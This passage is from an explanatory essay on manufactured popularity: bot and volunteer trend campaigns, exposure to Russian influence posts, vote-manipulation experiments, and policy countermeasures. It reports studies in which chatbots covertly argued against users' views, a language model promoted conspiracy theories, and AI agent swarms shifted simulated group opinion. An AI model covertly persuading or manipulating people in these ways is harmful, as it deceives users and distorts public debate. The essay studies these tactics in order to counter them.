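The Turkish bots got topics onto trend lists thousands of times, but volunteers can also do this without bots. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) describes 75 hashtag campaigns by India's governing party, the BJP, around the 2019 election. Organisers shared a few hundred prepared tweets through WhatsApp groups, and volunteers posted them from their own accounts at an agreed time. Of the 75 hashtags, 62 trended across India on the day of their campaign.

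Researchers know much less about how many people see a fake trend, because only platforms have full records of what they show to whom. The best evidence on exposure concerns ordinary posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds before the 2016 election. It estimates that 32 million Americans had at least one post from the Russian operation in their feeds, whether or not they read it.

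Despite that large number, the posts were spread unevenly. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. (One percent of this sample is only 15 people, so the 70% figure is imprecise.) In a typical week, the median respondent's feed contained no posts from the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

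Few people saw the posts by following a Russian account. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through reposts, mostly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. So the operation persuaded some real users to pass its messages on.

### How many people join in

Schlessinger and colleagues estimated how many people use a hashtag because it is trending. This is normally hard to measure, since a news event can cause both the trend and the tweets. Fake trends avoid the problem because no event lies behind them. The researchers used the 75 Indian hashtags and 418 Turkish ones from July 2019, removed the campaigns' own tweets, and looked for people who used a hashtag although nobody they followed had done so. These people had probably found it on the trend list. The model was

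$$\ln N=b+\lambda L+cF+(g+kL)\,t$$

where $N$ is the expected number of new tweets with a hashtag in period $t$, $b$ is the hashtag's own baseline, $L$ is 1 once the hashtag is trending and 0 before, and $F$ counts tweets by people who had already met it through accounts they follow. The last term allows for growth over time, at a rate that can change once the hashtag is trending. When a hashtag reaches the list, new tweets multiply by $e^{\lambda}$.

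New tweets rose by 60% to 130% within five minutes. Few people had been using the hashtags beforehand, so the increase was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect faded quickly. Fake trends in Turkey stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes. Even if the effect had lasted that whole time, it would have added only about a hundred tweets, not counting any that those tweets inspired.

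The Indian estimate is probably too low. The method excluded anyone who followed an account that had already used the hashtag, and some BJP accounts had millions of followers. It also missed people who liked or reposted tweets without tweeting the hashtag themselves. One of the researchers was a paid consultant to Twitter while the team revised the paper.

The list did help campaigns reach new audiences. In India, people who seemed to have found a hashtag on the list were less active and less well connected than other participants. But they introduced it to about 40% of their followers, compared with 20% for participants who had seen it through accounts they followed.

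On forums, early upvotes attract more upvotes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Positive manipulation made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Users tended to correct negative manipulation.

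Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, they randomly gave 93,019 new posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. Not counting the experimental vote, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a score of at least 2,000 about 25% more likely. A downvote lowered the final score by 5%.

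The two experiments had different results for comments. On Reddit, an upvote gave comments no such gain, and a downvote cut their scores by 37%. This may be because Reddit ranks comments by score, so a downvoted comment moves down the page before anyone can offset the downvote, while the other site ordered comments by time. The Reddit results therefore combine a vote's effect on what people think of a post with its effect on how many people see it. Neither experiment measured whether readers believed what they upvoted.

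### How much coordinated accounts add to a cascade

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, by Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, measures how well coordinated accounts spread a post. For each chain of reposts, or cascade, the researchers counted the organic accounts that reposted directly from a coordinated one. They then divided this by the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from any positions in the cascade:

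$$\rho=\frac{I_{\text{observed}}}{I_{\text{best}}}$$

$\rho$ measures how well placed the coordinated accounts were, not what share of the spread they caused. Suppose 49 accounts repost a message, 20 of them directly from its author. One of the 49 is coordinated, and two organic accounts repost from it. The best position for one coordinated account would have been the author's, with 20 direct reposts, so $\rho$ is 2/20, or 0.1. But the coordinated account brought in only two of the 49 reposts, or 4%.

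In 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British general election, $\rho$ was high mainly in small cascades and settled at around 0.1 in larger ones. It was much higher in several state-backed operations. The researchers also simulated messages that started from an operation's accounts and had a 30% chance of passing along each repost link. Messages from most of the Iranian operations, and from those in Cuba and Ecuador, tended to spread further than messages from an equal number of highly central accounts. Messages from the Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally spread less far.

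These results could partly be artifacts of the data. The operations come from the labelled datasets described earlier, and the organic accounts' much shorter records could distort which accounts look central. In the British data, some of the accounts that a detector flagged as coordinated may have been ordinary campaigners. In addition, $\rho$ does not show what would have happened without the coordinated accounts, because people might have found the same post another way.

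### Does any of this change beliefs?

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's political views, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of views and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Their best estimate was that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. A 0.78-point rise is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points), though Clinton would have needed to flip several states to win the election.

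The study was observational and covered only Twitter. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have had more effect.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* comes closer to testing false consensus. In this 2026 experiment, people repeatedly gave their opinions while several AI agents took positions. On factual questions, people changed their minds sooner and further when a majority of the agents agreed than when agreement spread gradually. The difference was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on when it was measured. People relied less on the agents when expressing preferences. It is unclear whether the effect would be as large in a social media feed, where people can scroll past posts.

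Adding more AI agents to a group does not always increase their influence. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups of people who were settling on shared conventions. The strength of the consensus did not change steadily in one direction as the share of agents grew. People also resisted expressions that they thought came from an AI.

AI can be very persuasive in open conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with experts, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Bots that repost a hashtag or leave one-line comments lack most of this advantage.

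Persuasion is much less effective when the user has not agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second was unmodified, and the third was also unmodified but was followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations (21 points).

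This experiment is only indirect evidence about fake popularity, because each participant talked to one chatbot, which made arguments but did not pretend that thousands of people agreed with them. A fake trend offers hardly any argument but strongly hints at what other people think. The experiment does suggest that results from conversations people have agreed to are a poor predictor of how messages affect people who come across them while doing something else. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

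People can also change their beliefs without spreading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the model argued for the theory, participants' belief in it rose substantially, but their practice social media posts hardly changed. In Turkey, by contrast, many people spread the hashtag against Syrians by using it to object.

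### What the simulations of collective belief assume

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, but on simulated people. They used 200 language-model agents as the simulated people, gave them starting opinions from real Reddit users, and added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority. After 50 rounds of discussion, the simulated people had moved towards the added agents' side by very different amounts.

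| Topic | AI agents' position | On that side without AI agents | With 80 AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues think the AI agents did best where consensus was weak, as on capitalism, and worst where it was strong, as on feminism. Their figures do not fit this explanation, because without AI agents, more of the simulated people favoured capitalism (89.4%) than feminism (79.5%).

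On abortion, five or twenty AI agents had no detectable effect, and the opposing side began to hold its share only with forty. Effects lasted longer if the AI agents stayed longer. When they left after round 10, opinion soon returned almost to where it would have been without them. When they left after round 30, the opposing share stayed 5.5 points higher.

Visibility seemed to matter more than the number of agents. In a group of 50 simulated people, a single AI agent raised the share who agreed with it from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. This may mainly show how easily language models are swayed, because one stranger probably couldn't persuade about a third of a real group. If people did behave this way, a place on a trend list would be very valuable.

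Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give good reason for that suspicion in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views before and after they read Reddit comments, and had six language models imitate each person. The models changed their views more often than the people did, but by less each time. Over 50 rounds, these small changes could add up to a large shift that real people would not make.

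The models also failed to predict people's final views unless given their real starting views. He and colleagues did supply real starting opinions, but from the second round on, their agents responded to opinions generated by other models. AI agents also made up 29% of the participants, far more than on any real platform.

### Changing what rankings count

A platform can interrupt a campaign earliest by changing how it counts the engagement that makes a topic trend. Twitter could have stopped the Turkish attacks by subtracting deleted tweets from the count, as Schlessinger and colleagues also recommend. Schroeder and colleagues would go further and give less weight to any engagement that appears synthetic. That depends on detection, and mistaking real engagement for synthetic would make genuine movements less visible.

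Platforms can also remove their trending lists, as Facebook did in 2018. This would take away the target for manipulation, but it would also make it harder for people with few followers to reach strangers.

Forums could weaken the influence of early votes by changing the order of posts. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random ordering produced the least biased ratings, though it could show people a lot of uninteresting material.

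### Making accounts more expensive

Fake popularity is cheap because accounts are cheap. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees, cryptographic proof that an account belongs to a person, passkeys, and reputations that carry over between services. Jinxue Zhang and colleagues bought 1,000 accounts for $57, and a fee of one dollar per account would have raised that to $1,057. A fee would not have stopped the Turkish operators from using other people's accounts, so the proposal also includes rechecking owners periodically.

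Schroeder and colleagues admit that proof of personhood is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identification, and biometric checks create privacy risks. Rules that require real names could endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They therefore favour systems that verify people but let them post anonymously. An organisation would still have to do the verifying, and dissidents may not trust it to keep their identities secret.

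Cheap accounts make it unnecessary for separate operators to form federations and pool their accounts. Making accounts scarcer and more expensive might have the side effect of encouraging these federations, because operators gain most from pooling when they can't easily buy more accounts.

### Removing networks

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of the results. The scans would check who is posting and whether they are independent, so nobody would have to judge whether a post is true. But genuine grassroots movements also coordinate in bursts, so the scans could flag them too.

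Removal also has to be fast. A trend has its main effect in the first few minutes, so removing accounts weeks later can only prevent the next trend. Removing a few accounts early can help a lot if they supply most of the posts people see. In the Russian operation, 1% of the accounts supplied 89% of the posts that Eady and colleagues found in people's feeds.

### Labels and counter-messages

Labels add information to a post without removing it. In simulations, warnings slowed misinformation, but people are less likely than language models to heed them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved their views by almost 10 points, whether a label attributed the message to AI or to a human expert.

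Those labels described who wrote a message. A label saying that the message's support looked coordinated might work better against fake popularity, because it would correct the false impression that many people agree. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label suspicious posts in this way and let users hide them. Scoring posts on the user's device would protect privacy. But if users' reports fed into a shared warning system, a swarm could report its opponents and approve its own propaganda.

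Schroeder and colleagues also consider openly labelled AI agents that post corrections. Corrections can work. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, they reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But Schroeder and colleagues call these agents perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use them to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow the agents only against verified manipulation, with independent oversight and published criteria. They also doubt that well-meaning swarms could outcompete malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily and honest campaigners can't use impersonation.

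### Cutting payment for fake engagement

Many operators sell popularity, so reducing their income could work even when platforms can't identify every account. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, exclude synthetic engagement from revenue sharing and publish audited figures for bot traffic. They would apply the rules to political parties and their contractors too. These measures would do little against a state-funded operation, which doesn't need advertising money.

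In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake followers, views and similar signals since October 2024. It applies when the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the signals were fake, and when the purpose is commercial, so it might not cover a campaign that buys a political trend. It also does not target the platforms that display the numbers.

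### Audits, access and legal duties

Outside researchers can't measure most of these effects without platforms' data. A platform could hide a fake trend from a random group of users and compare their later posts with everyone else's, which would provide much stronger evidence than outsiders can get. Schroeder and colleagues propose data access for researchers and an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

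The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of this. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must also undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations but does not specify what a trend list should count.

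In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the act. The Commission objected to barriers that kept researchers from public data, to X's advertising archive, and to paid blue checkmarks that suggested X had verified an account's owner when it had not meaningfully done so. Britain's Online Safety Act is narrower and requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal foreign interference. The United States has no comparable federal law for platforms.

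Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, because platforms have mixed incentives. They suggest that advertising markets and app stores drop platforms that do not comply. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that such rules could hold back decentralised networks, which have no central company to carry out the checks.

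Another obstacle is that the politicians who would have to pass these rules may benefit from manipulation. India's trend campaigns, for example, promoted the ruling party.
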